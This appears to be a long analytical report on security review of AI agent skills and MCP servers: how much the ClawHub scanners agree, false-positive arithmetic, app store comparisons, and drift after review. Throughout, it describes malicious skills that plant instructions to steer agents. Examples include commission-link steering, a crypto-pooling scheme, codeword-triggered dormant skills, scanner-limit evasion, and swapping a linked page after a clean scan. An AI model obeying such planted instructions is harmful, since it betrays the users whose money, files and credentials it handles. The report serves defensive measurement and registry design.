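*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, found that three scanners rarely all flagged the same skills, which suggests that they look for different things or are not good at finding them. The paper compared the scanners' results, as of 31 May 2026, for the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, more than half, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the total. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

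The scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal runs the files through about seventy antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones. It is suited to finding known malware in bundled programs, but not to judging whether a skill's instructions give an agent too much freedom. The static scanner searches text and code for patterns such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands, without considering the skill's purpose. SkillSpector uses a language model to compare the instructions with the skill's stated purpose and abilities. Its warnings often concern excessive authority, so a high score can be correct for a harmless skill. It gave the maximum score of 100 to a skill that openly copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login from the user's desktop program.

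| Scanner | Flagged skills | Share of all skills | Flagged by this scanner only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% | 1,821 |
| Static scanner | 4,434 | 6.57% | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% | 26,527 |

SkillSpector accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag, so the 81.9% figure mostly reflects how readily it issues warnings. The overlap between SkillSpector and VirusTotal is also low partly because SkillSpector flags far more skills. Even if it had flagged everything that VirusTotal did, only 16% of the skills flagged by either scanner would have been flagged by both, compared with the actual 9.4%. SkillSpector flagged 63% of VirusTotal's positives and 49% of all skills, so a VirusTotal flag makes a SkillSpector flag only a little more likely.

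ClawHub combines the scanner results with other information to give each skill an overall verdict. It rated 37.8% of skills suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The scanners' different specialities show in the suspicious skills, of which SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and the other two scanners about 12% each.

The pattern seems to reverse among the 206 malicious skills, of which VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of them and flagged the other 14, so the 6.8% reflects missing results and doesn't show how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills. Koc and colleagues, however, take the reversal as evidence that the two scanners cover different kinds of danger.

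The verdicts can't establish which scanner was right, because a language model produced them and no human checked them for the published dataset. The model's input also included the scanners' results, so agreement between a scanner and the verdict may only mean that the model relied on the scanner's result. SkillSpector uses a language model too, and two such models may make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts "silver" labels for these reasons, and they warn that another model could separate clean from suspicious differently.

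Some verdicts also depend on policy. ClawHub rated a browser skill malicious because it advertised ways to get around tests that block automated visitors, though it may be harmless to the person who installs it. ClawHub rated a TV remote control suspicious because its author, a known OpenClaw maintainer, had not properly disclosed that it also accepted commands through a messaging service.

Human judgement provides a better standard, at least for a small group of skills. Xiong and Zhang had two annotators label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, and then discuss their disagreements. The annotators flagged any definite concern that deserved a human review, which is a broader category than malice. The scanners each caught between 22% and 61% of the skills the annotators flagged. The sample came from 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived version from March,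 so the rates may not hold for the rest of the registry.

Different specialities explain much of the disagreement between the scanners. But if the best of three scanners misses almost two in five of the skills that people consider worth reviewing, ordinary mistakes must explain some of it too. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, write however that the disagreement does not reflect deficiencies in the scanners.

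### Why most flags are wrong when malice is rare

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious, matching the 0.16% rate. A very good scanner detects 99% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

1. It flags 99% of the 160 malicious skills, which is about 158.
2. It flags 1% of the 99,840 harmless skills, which is about 998.
3. Of the 1,156 flagged skills, 158 are malicious, so the scanner's precision is about 14%.

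Six out of seven flags are wrong because the scanner checks far more harmless skills than malicious ones. If half of the skills were malicious, 99% of the same scanner's flags would be correct.

Scanner makers usually test on collections in which malicious examples are common, so the precision they report doesn't apply to a real registry. Guo and colleagues tested npm scanners on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 benign ones. The best, IntelGuard, detected 93.82% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 108 benign ones, for a precision of 98.24%. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 9% in a population where 0.16% of packages were malicious. That estimate may be slightly low, because the benign packages in the test were popular, and popular packages tend to cause more false alarms.

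Scanners for skills have higher false-positive rates. The best of the six that Yang and colleagues tested missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones, which would give a precision of 2.3% at the same prevalence. Cisco's, the best one that a registry uses, missed fewer malicious skills (4.9%) but flagged 17.8% of benign ones. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner flagged 40 of 60 benign skills when it used a language model. The two studies used different skills and different rules for what counted as a flag, so a tester cannot look up a single false-positive rate for a scanner.

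False alarms often come from treating a sensitive action as a sign of malice. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers. A scanner reported critical problems in 11 of the skills, and eight of those name a password-like setting in their own headers. The library's maintainers list this pattern, in which a skill reads its own access key to use its own service, as a known false alarm.

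A second check can greatly raise precision. If another scanner with the same error rates examined the 1,156 flagged skills and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 157 malicious skills and only 10 harmless ones. In practice the mistakes are not independent, because two scanners that both react to password handling will both flag the password manager. Two methods had flagged each of Holzbauer and colleagues' 2,887 cases, yet nearly all looked harmless in context. A useful second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as the behaviour that Liu and colleagues recorded in their containers.

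### Correcting a count

A researcher who knows how often a scanner is wrong can correct its count without finding each mistake. The simplest correction is:

corrected prevalence = observed prevalence × precision

Kraishan scanned 14,353 MCP servers whose code he could obtain, looking for eight kinds of weakness, four of them severe. These are mostly vulnerabilities, such as a server that accepts connections from anyone. The scanner flagged at least one severe weakness in 11.14% of the servers. He then read 42 flagged examples of each kind, except one that the scanner never found, and judged how many were real.

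| Severe weakness | Observed | Real among 42 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server open to anyone on the network | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Outsiders may be able to run commands | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Server passes a user's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |
| Hidden instructions in a tool's description | 0% | none to check | none |

The corrected rates add up to about 7.6%. Correcting the rate for each kind of weakness separately matters because the scanner's precision ranged from 17% to 79% among the severe ones. The risk of outsiders running commands looked more common than credential misuse before correction, but was only a third as common afterwards.

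The corrected figure is still uncertain. One person judged all the examples, and the sample of 42 is small enough that the rate for open servers could plausibly be anywhere from 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction also removes false alarms but does not account for weaknesses the scanner missed.

Kraishan checked 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two. He describes this miss rate as small, but the scanner left about 244,000 files unflagged. If those 120 were typical, roughly 4,100 unflagged files would contain a real problem, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings the scanner reported, many of which were false. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the plausible range runs from about 1,200 files to 14,400. The problems may also be concentrated in a few servers, or in servers the scanner had already flagged for something else. Still, the true rate could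 be well above 7.6%.

To allow for missed cases as well as false alarms, epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *s* the scanner's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of components that it flags, *a*, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

*a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

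Solving for *p* gives the estimator:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example of 100,000 skills, the scanner flagged 1.157%. Entering 99% for *s* and 1% for *f* gives (1.157% − 1%) / (99% − 1%) = 0.16%, which is the correct figure.

The formula works well for common properties but badly for rare ones, where it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the tester believes the false-positive rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%. The scanner will flag 1.257% of the skills, and she will estimate a prevalence of 0.26%, over 60% too high. If the real rate is 0.8%, her estimate will be slightly below zero. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, she would need to test the scanner on about 38,000 skills known to be harmless, whereas Yang and colleagues had 591.

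For a common property such as high exposure, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate barely changes the estimate. If a scanner with 80% sensitivity flags half of all skills, the estimate is 57.1% with an assumed false-positive rate of 10% and 56.5% with a rate of 11%. Correction can therefore produce a useful estimate of how many skills are over-privileged, if people agree on how much authority each task needs. For malicious skills, it is usually better to confirm individual cases, as Liu and colleagues did, and then examine a large random sample of the unflagged skills to estimate how many attacks the scanner missed.

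### What a count of public components leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate scanner can only count the components it receives. Liu and colleagues' collection left out private repositories and skills that people share directly or companies use internally. Kraishan had no code for a third of the servers in the MCP registry, mostly because he could find no working repository. Some of these servers are services whose owners keep the code private. If those owners are more or less careful than average, the unsafe rate among servers with readable code will be wrong for the rest.

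A scan also covers only some of the conditions in which people will use a component. Half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' study could run commands on the computer, but the researchers saw only 8% do so when they ran each skill, usually once. Some skills came with a setup script that would permanently change the agent's settings, but no other file mentioned the script, so the agent never ran it. Liu and colleagues found two skills that stay inactive until they receive a particular codeword, so a tester who doesn't know the codeword could run them repeatedly without seeing the attack.

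Harm depends on exposure, meaning how much people use the unsafe components, so prevalence alone does not measure it. Liu and colleagues' containers held fake passwords, and Kraishan ran none of the servers he scanned, so neither study counted any victims. If a registry of 100,000 skills contains 160 malicious ones and ten people install each, 1,600 installations are at risk. A single malicious skill installed by 50,000 people would put about 31 times as many installations at risk, even though the prevalence would be 160 times lower.

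## Review before a component is published

In an *admission review*, a registry decides whether to accept, reject, label or restrict a component before users can install it. Labeling a component means listing it with a warning. Restricting it might mean hiding it from search or limiting who can install it. The review has to come first because people could install a harmful component while a later scan is still running.

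Many components are never reviewed before admission. The maintainers of the official MCP registry, for example, leave code scanning to others. Among the skill registries that Yang and colleagues surveyed, ClawHub, skillmd.com and skills.sh each use several scanners, while skillsmp.com and skills.rest use none. Registries also evaluate different qualities. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub looks mainly for security problems, but SkillHub scores skills on six qualities, including security, practicality and innovation. A skill can therefore score well on most of these qualities and still be unsafe.

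### Checking the component, its publisher and its permissions

Reviewers can check the component itself by scanning its files, reading its instructions or running it. This is the check most likely to reveal a malicious script.

Reviewers can check the publisher to establish who is answerable for the component. They may ask whether the account controls the name it publishes under, whether a real person is behind the account, and whether its earlier uploads caused problems. Knowing the publisher's identity makes a ban harder to evade, but the code may still be unsafe.

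Permission limits restrict what a component can do after installation. For instance, the accounting firm's minutes skill might have access to only one folder. Such a limit protects the user even when reviewers have misjudged the component, but only if the agent or the operating system enforces it, since stating the limit in the component's listing doesn't prevent the component from exceeding it.

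### What app stores count

The large app stores combine all three. On Google Play, developers verify their identity, automated checks and human reviewers examine each app, and Android controls the app's access to the phone. Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it kept over 1.75 million policy-violating apps off the store, banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, and stopped more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. Google also says it runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and checks apps again after publication.

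The number of refused apps doesn't reveal how many harmful ones got through. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 1.75 million refused apps were harmful, and that reviewers catch a share *s* of harmful apps. The number they missed is then:

missed = 1.75 million × (1 − *s*) / *s*

Google would report the same number of refusals if its reviewers caught 99% of harmful apps and missed about 17,700, or caught 90% and missed about 194,000. The number missed is even harder to estimate because some refused apps are harmless. For example, Google lists broken links to privacy policies among the common reasons for rejection.

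Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Google refused 2.36 million apps in 2024, and the figure fell by about a quarter the following year. Google credits its protections with discouraging bad actors. Its new checks before submission may also have helped honest developers fix problems early, which would reduce refusals without changing the number of harmful apps. The figure would also have fallen if reviewers had caught a smaller share of harmful apps.

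Apple publishes somewhat more detail. *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company received 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and refused over 2 million, including nearly 800,000 updates to existing apps. It refused about 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, 371,000 for spam, copying other apps or misleading users, and 22,000 for hidden features. Even if these groups don't overlap, they cover fewer than half of the refusals.

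Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities before their developers altered them to commit fraud. This figure is the closest either company comes to counting its review failures, but it includes only the apps Apple caught, and reviewers may have judged the original versions correctly.

Independent evidence is scarce. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps sometimes get past Apple's reviewers, but gives no rate. To measure the rate, outside experts could closely inspect a random sample of newly accepted apps, or testers could submit disarmed copies of known harmful apps and count how many the store accepts. Neither company's yearly figures include such a test.

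### Alexa skills and custom GPTs

Outside researchers have examined the stores for earlier AI assistants. In 2021, Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. These skills are small voice-operated apps, unrelated to the instruction folders that agents use. According to Koc and colleagues' summary of the study, Amazon's vetting was weak, and developers could publish under any name, so a skill published under a bank's name might not have come from the bank. Skills did not fully disclose their permissions, and developers could change the program behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

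Shen, Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 custom GPTs from OpenAI's store over eight months for *GPTracker* (2025). Using a language model's scores and human review, they identified 2,051 built for ten kinds of forbidden purposes. That is 0.27% of the collection, and probably an underestimate. The researchers recorded 28,464 conversations, so they talked to at most 4% of the GPTs.

Some custom GPTs have Actions, which connect them to outside services and can send a user's data to those services. *An in depth investigation of data collection in LLM app ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected. If OpenAI had required clear disclosure, it would have had to reject about 94% of them or wait for their makers to write better privacy policies. Reviewers can enforce a rule more easily from the start than after thousands of components have been published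 without meeting it.

### How ClawHub reviews a skill

ClawHub added scanning in February 2026, after attackers had uploaded many malicious skills to it. OpenClaw, which runs the registry, announced that it would send every skill to VirusTotal. ClawHub's software bundled each skill's files, computed a content hash and looked it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the bundle, ClawHub uploaded it for analysis. According to VirusTotal (2026), a Google language model then read the whole package, starting with SKILL.md and then any scripts it mentioned.

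ClawHub automatically approved skills that the model judged benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. But the scan ran after publication, so it was not yet an admission review. OpenClaw called the scan "not a silver bullet", because a skill can give an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language without matching known malware.

By June, ClawHub had a longer pipeline, which Koc and colleagues divide into four stages: scan, evaluate, skill card and sign. ClawHub checks the publisher first. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide, it confirms that the account may publish for the owner it names, and a plugin whose name begins with an organisation's handle must come from that organisation's account. This rule guards against scope squatting, in which somebody takes a name prefix that users associate with someone else. Underhill (2026) reported the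 problem in June in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*.

In June, ClawHub scanned skills with VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and its own static scanner. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page now lists SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, but no longer lists VirusTotal, which was in another version of the page. ClawHub rejects any skill with compiled Python files because Tencent's scanner can't yet inspect them.

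**Evaluate.** An AI agent called ClawScan receives the scanners' findings, along with the skill's origin and the publisher's moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector warnings don't block a skill automatically, however many there are. OpenClaw mentions one skill that ClawScan rated only suspicious despite 173 warnings. Of the 206 skills rated malicious in Koc and colleagues' dataset, 50 had no positive result from any scanner, so ClawScan must have relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin.

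ClawHub attaches a page called a skill card, which lists who published the skill, what it can do, what ClawScan found and where the files came from. ClawHub verifies these facts itself rather than copying them from the publisher's description.

The signing stage was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote. A digital signature would let a user's software confirm that a skill is exactly the version ClawHub reviewed, but it would not make the review more accurate.

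OpenClaw now also requires a release to pass security checks before anyone can find or install it. ClawHub won't publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time. In an earlier version of the publishing guide, OpenClaw warned only that new releases might stay out of the install pages until review finished.

Skills that get through review carry a label, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Warn", and a separate risk level for how much power they have. But warnings are less useful when most skills have one. In Koc and colleagues' dataset, 25,504 skills had a suspicious verdict and another 13,633 had a clean verdict but a SkillSpector advisory, together making up 58% of the registry. Koc and colleagues also cite studies in which software developers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings from security tools.

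### What got past the checks

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences. The team found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of the malicious skills posed as assistants for traders and delivered password-stealing programs to Macs. Both closely resembled more than 300 skills from the attack that had led ClawHub to add scanning, yet ClawHub passed one and had no verdict on the other. A third skill also delivered a password stealer, and its maker had exploited a limit on what scanners will read.

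The other two made money for their publishers without conventional malware. One offered advice on banks and brokers, but told the agent always to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time by editing a list on a website. The other skill had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, and the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before passing any on. An antivirus engine is unlikely to recognise either scheme, so a reviewer would have to work out whose interests the instructions serve.

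OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 did not state how many skills it had examined, so its findings can't be used to calculate a miss rate. All five predate SkillSpector's addition to the pipeline and the current rule that holds back unchecked releases.

Later misses on another registry suggest that adding scanners doesn't solve the problem. In November, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described a campaign that had been running since July. One of the fake skills was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

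Some misses happen after a scanner has found the evidence. Yang and colleagues studied how detectors reached their decisions and found cases in which a detector had detected malicious behaviour but rated it too mild to block, or a language model had classified the finding as harmless or outside its task. They then rewrote the instructions for one detector, skill-vetter, and its average F1 score improved in eight of nine test settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points. Registries could therefore catch more malicious skills by changing how their existing tools rate the evidence they find.

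### Where the comparison with app stores fails

App store review is effective partly because users have few ways around it. Apple reports blocking 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or open apps from outside its store and the marketplaces it approves. Android is more open, and in 2025 Google's scanner for Android phones identified over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, which its app review does not cover. That is about fifteen times the number of apps Google refused on Play.

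Skills are closer to the Android case. If ClawHub refuses a skill, the publisher can put the same folder on GitHub, where registries that don't scan skills may index it. One of them, skillsmp.com, lists over four million skill files, roughly sixty times the number of skills on ClawHub in July. The accounting firm's agent fetches its invoice skill directly from the bookkeeper's repository, so even a perfect review at ClawHub wouldn't protect the firm. An agent's maker could check skills at installation wherever they come from, much as Google scans apps from outside its store.

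A phone's operating system also keeps apps apart from one another and asks the user before sharing contacts or location, but a skill usually runs without these protections. Security researcher Ian Ahl, quoted in The Hacker News, contrasts agents with browser extensions, which run with some isolation. In February 2026, OpenClaw's agent had access to the whole system unless the user switched on a sandbox, an isolated area for running tools. A reviewer's mistake can therefore do more damage with a skill than with a phone app.

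Sandboxes would help against password stealers, but much less against the dishonest financial adviser. That skill needed permission only to fetch a web page and answer questions, which an honest adviser would need too. The harm came from a plain-language instruction about which links to recommend. The effect of such an instruction also depends on the user's model, and a registry's operators don't know which model each user has.

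Verified identity is the easiest of the app stores' advantages to copy. Google requires a real, accountable person or company behind every app in its store and is extending the requirement to Android apps distributed elsewhere. ClawHub's publishing check is weaker. It establishes that an account has the right to use a name, but a banned publisher may be able to return with a new account. Identity checks don't stop all fraud, though. Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2025 and rejected 138,000 applicants.

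Most skills are short and readable, which is an advantage over apps for a reviewer. About four in five skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset had no additional files, and the median instruction file among the clean ones was just under 4,000 characters, which a person can read in a few minutes.

### What a strict gate costs

Strict review before publication saves users from repeating the same work. Unit 42 advises organisations to verify each publisher and audit a skill's files line by line, but an accounting firm with one technician won't do that for every skill, and if a hundred such firms did, they would all be reading the same files. Users' reviews are no substitute either, since Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment.

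The cost of human review depends on how much people read. About 41,000 of the skills on ClawHub in June had appeared in March and April, or about 676 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken 14 people working eight hours every day. This estimate excludes updates, and ClawHub now scans thousands of releases a day. Apple's reviewers and software handle about 25,000 submissions a day, so that volume is possible to handle, but Apple has commission from its store to pay for the work.

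A registry could instead have people read only the most powerful skills. Pandey and colleagues rated about a quarter of skills as having high or critical exposure. If that share held for new listings, four people could have read every such skill at the spring peak. They would have missed harmful skills with few powers, but those can usually do less damage.

Delay is a smaller problem when software makes the decisions. The standard deadline is 30 minutes for plugins submitted through ClawHub's automated publishing workflow. But when the checks stop working, ClawHub publishes nothing, so even a release that fixes a dangerous fault has to wait.

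False rejections are harder to avoid. If ClawHub received 2,000 harmless releases a day and refused every one that its scanner flagged, it would wrongly reject 126 a day with the most accurate detector in Yang and colleagues' tests, and 356 with the best one that a registry uses. Some of these mistakes come from crude rules, such as those that treat the word "ignore" as a sign that a skill is trying to override the user, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research in which package registry operators wanted almost no false positives, a standard that the detectors tested did not meet. These error rates are tolerable if a person reviews each flagged release, but not if the registry refuses it automatically.

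The gatekeeper also gains power over publishers. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide a publisher's future releases until staff have reviewed a problem. It checks daily for signs of abuse, and may act against an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. Publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version and submit a corrected version. Those who lose their accounts can appeal, but the appeal goes to ClawHub, which wrote the rules and made the original decision.

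Publishing the review software makes this power easier to check. OpenClaw released *ClawScan* (2026) as open source in July, so publishers can run the same kind of review themselves and dispute the result with evidence. Attackers can also run it and revise a skill until the skill passes.

For now, a publisher whom ClawHub refuses can still offer the skill elsewhere, so the refusal does less harm to the publisher than one from Apple would. If agents accepted only skills that ClawHub had approved, attackers would find its review much harder to avoid, but an honest publisher who was wrongly refused couldn't offer the skill anywhere else.

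## Changes after review and when to check again

A review covers only the version reviewers examined, and makers often publish another version soon afterwards. *Drift* is any change in a component, or in what it advertises, after its last check. To decide when to check again, registry operators need to know how often components change and which changes they can detect.

### Four kinds of drift

The description in a component's listing can change. In the official MCP registry, this description is limited to 100 characters. The registry can detect every change to it, but not changes to the descriptions of individual tools, because its records leave those out.

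Bharti found 861 servers whose descriptions stated how many tools they offered. Over 89 days, their makers raised the stated number 248 times and lowered it 17 times. One server went from 8 tools to 27 in a single day, so a reviewer who had approved the first 8 would not have seen the other 19.

The code can change too. ClawHub stores the skills it lists, so it can compare two versions file by file. The official MCP registry stores no code, so a change appears there only as a new version number. Version numbers are also a poor guide to the size of a change. *Inside the Skill Market* found that some authors on ClawHub, the only marketplace in the study with version information, had released the same skill repeatedly without changing anything important.

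A remote server's endpoint, the web address where agents reach it, can move to another host. The registry records the move if the maker submits the new address, but it can't detect a new program running at the old address.

Finally, a component's behaviour can change, so that the same request produces a different result. New code, new data or an updated library can cause this. A listing doesn't show behaviour, so a registry would have to run the component to detect the change.

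### How often listings change

Bharti's 120 saved copies of the official MCP registry contain 19,099 servers. For each server in each copy, Bharti hashed the whole record and, separately, the description alone, then compared the hashes from one copy to the next. The median rate of change was 1.47% of records per day.

It is tempting to turn this daily rate into a monthly one by compounding. If every server had the same chance of changing each day, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be:

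1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

When Bharti followed real groups of servers for 30 days, only 11.9% of them changed. The gap between predicted and measured change grows over longer periods.

| Days | Predicted share of changed records | Measured share | Measured share with a new description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

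The formula fails because it assumes that each change is equally likely to affect any server. Suppose a registry has 1,000 servers and 15 of them change each day. If the same 15 change every day, 1.5% of the servers will have changed after 30 days. If no server changes twice, the figure is 45%, and if the 15 are picked at random each day, it is about 36%.

A small share of servers in the MCP registry accounts for most of the changes. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between copies of the registry, 75.2% never changed, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61.2% of all 15,805 changes.

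The 30-day figure is fairly reliable, since three separate periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure is less reliable because it covers only servers from the first days of the study, when the registry was about a fifth of its later size.

Servers change most often when they are new, with 38.0 changes per 1,000 servers per day in their first week on the registry and 6.9 in their tenth. Part of that decline is because the two weeks cover different servers, but among the servers Bharti could follow throughout, the rate still fell from 20.2 to 6.9. A check done on the day a server is listed therefore goes out of date sooner than one done two months later.

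### Why past changes are a poor guide

A registry that saves time by rechecking only the servers that have changed most often could miss most later changes. Bharti ranked servers by their description changes in the first 44 days, then checked which descriptions changed afterwards. The top 5% of the ranking included only 19.3% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed. With 60 days of history, the figure was 21.5%.

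The ranking does contain useful information. When Bharti compared the two halves of the study, 13.8% of the servers that had changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, against 2.8% of the others. But only 5% of servers had changed their description during the 44 days, and the rest were far more numerous. For 1,000 servers, the arithmetic is roughly as follows:

1. Of the 50 servers with a past change, 13.8% change again, which is about 7.
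2. Of the 950 without one, 2.8% change, which is about 27.
3. Rechecking the first 50 therefore finds 7 of the 34 changes, or about 20%.

Rechecking more servers in order of their history doesn't solve the problem, because after the first 5% the servers have no history to rank by. The ranking also leaves out every server that joins the registry later, and these make up about half of the servers with changed descriptions. When they are counted, rechecking the top 5% catches only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions change.

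### What changed from one version to the next

Saved copies show changes during one period, but the registry's version records go back to its opening. Kraishan used these records in his August 2026 census to compare each version of a server with the previous one. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Among those, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or endpoints at some point, and 40.6% had silently changed their description or destination, keeping the same names and identifiers.

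Most of these cases are less sinister than the word "silently" suggests. Kraishan's method counts every new description as a silent change, even a spelling correction, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had a new description.

More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved their endpoint to a different host. The protocol does not notify agents already using such a server that their requests now go somewhere else. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

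Servers with silent changes were also more likely to have a severe weakness in their code, with an odds ratio of 2.96. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 8% of the servers without silent changes had a severe weakness, about 20% of the servers with silent changes would have one.

This doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Rewriting a description can't by itself open a server to strangers. Kraishan suggests that hasty or disorganised development leads to both. Size and age may also contribute, since larger and older servers had more severe findings and may have had more opportunities to change. The figure of 2.96 doesn't adjust for either. A registry could still use silent changes to choose which servers to inspect first, because it can detect them without access to the code.

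Kraishan's 51.1% seems to conflict with Bharti's finding that three-quarters of servers never changed, mostly because Kraishan left out servers with a single version, which could not have changed their record. Dividing his counts by all the servers in the registry gives much lower shares.

| Change | Share of the 8,900 servers with several versions | Share of all 21,643 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Description, packages or endpoints | 51.1% | 21.0% |
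| Any silent change | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Description | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Kraishan's records also cover a longer period, up to eleven months, and include each server's first days, when changes are most common. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Bharti followed servers that were already listed, for at most 89 days, so it makes sense that he found new descriptions in 6.9% of them, compared with 15.0% in Kraishan's records. Bharti also counted a new version number alone as a change, while Kraishan did not. Bharti's measured shares are the better guide for deciding when to recheck a server installed some time ago.

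### Changes in behaviour

Neither study ran any servers, so they could not measure changes in behaviour. Other researchers have tested how edits to a skill change what agents do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, sampled 7,959 skill files and found that makers had revised at least 40% of them, and that 55% of the revisions changed a rule or procedure.

The researchers then gave language models requests to which a newly added rule applied, along with either the old or the new version of the skill. Across 16 open-weight models, the share of answers that followed the rule was 41 percentage points higher with the new version. For example, the revised version of a note-taking skill told agents to read a particular index file. None of 80 answers complied under the old version, and 43 did under the new one.

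The effect is probably smaller in everyday use, since many requests have nothing to do with the new rule. An agent may also never open the skill's full text. When Wang and colleagues let four agents decide whether to read it, about half of the gain remained. The rules in the experiment were also ordinary, and a model might refuse a harmful instruction.

In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 750,898 recorded changes to 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that frequent revision is concentrated in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects. They left out skills with three or fewer recorded changes, so their data can't show how often a typical skill changes. They also scanned skills before and after edits meant to improve security, and few of the edits lowered the risk the scanner reported. Scanners miss many real problems, so they may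 miss real repairs too, but a registry shouldn't exempt an update from review because its maker calls it a security fix.

Developers add, remove and change the tools on MCP servers from one version to the next. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,273 versions of 515 servers published on npm. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The researchers also tested remote servers from 1,869 repositories every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of the confirmed internet-facing servers disappeared within three days. Registry listings last much longer. Only 133 of the servers Bharti had seen in the official registry were missing from it at the end of the study.

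To measure how changes affect agents, Liu, Hu and colleagues had a language model alter the code of 123 servers to imitate real updates. They compared how well 12 models completed 201 tasks with the original and the altered servers. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77, and newer models may do better still.

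One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original ticket tool, the agent searched for trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. A new version of the tool's description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched only one station in each city, and scored 5. Nobody had attacked the tool, and the new description was accurate.

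The test used only tasks that agents could solve with the original servers, which gave those versions an advantage, so these results don't show that newer tools are worse. In a separate test with real versions of 50 servers, agents scored lower on the historical versions than on the current ones. The lower scores seem to come from a mismatch between the task and the server version, so a firm that has built its routines around one version can expect some of them to fail when the version changes.

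Behaviour can also change while the version stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, then repeated identical requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers came to differ by more than their normal variation, although no server's recorded version had changed.

Three of the seven were weather tools, whose answers are supposed to change. Another recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and by day 55 its answers no longer resembled the recorded ones. In the last three, only the wording of some error messages changed, after the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers. Each server's version was fixed, but its makers had allowed a range of versions for one of its libraries, and the new installation apparently used a different version. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice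 in any of the seven cases.

### Harmful changes after a clean scan

Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how someone can exploit the time after a review. The Hacker News (2026) reported the first in June, a test in which a security firm called AIR published a skill that sent agents to an outside web page for setup instructions. At first the page led to genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same method to steal files.

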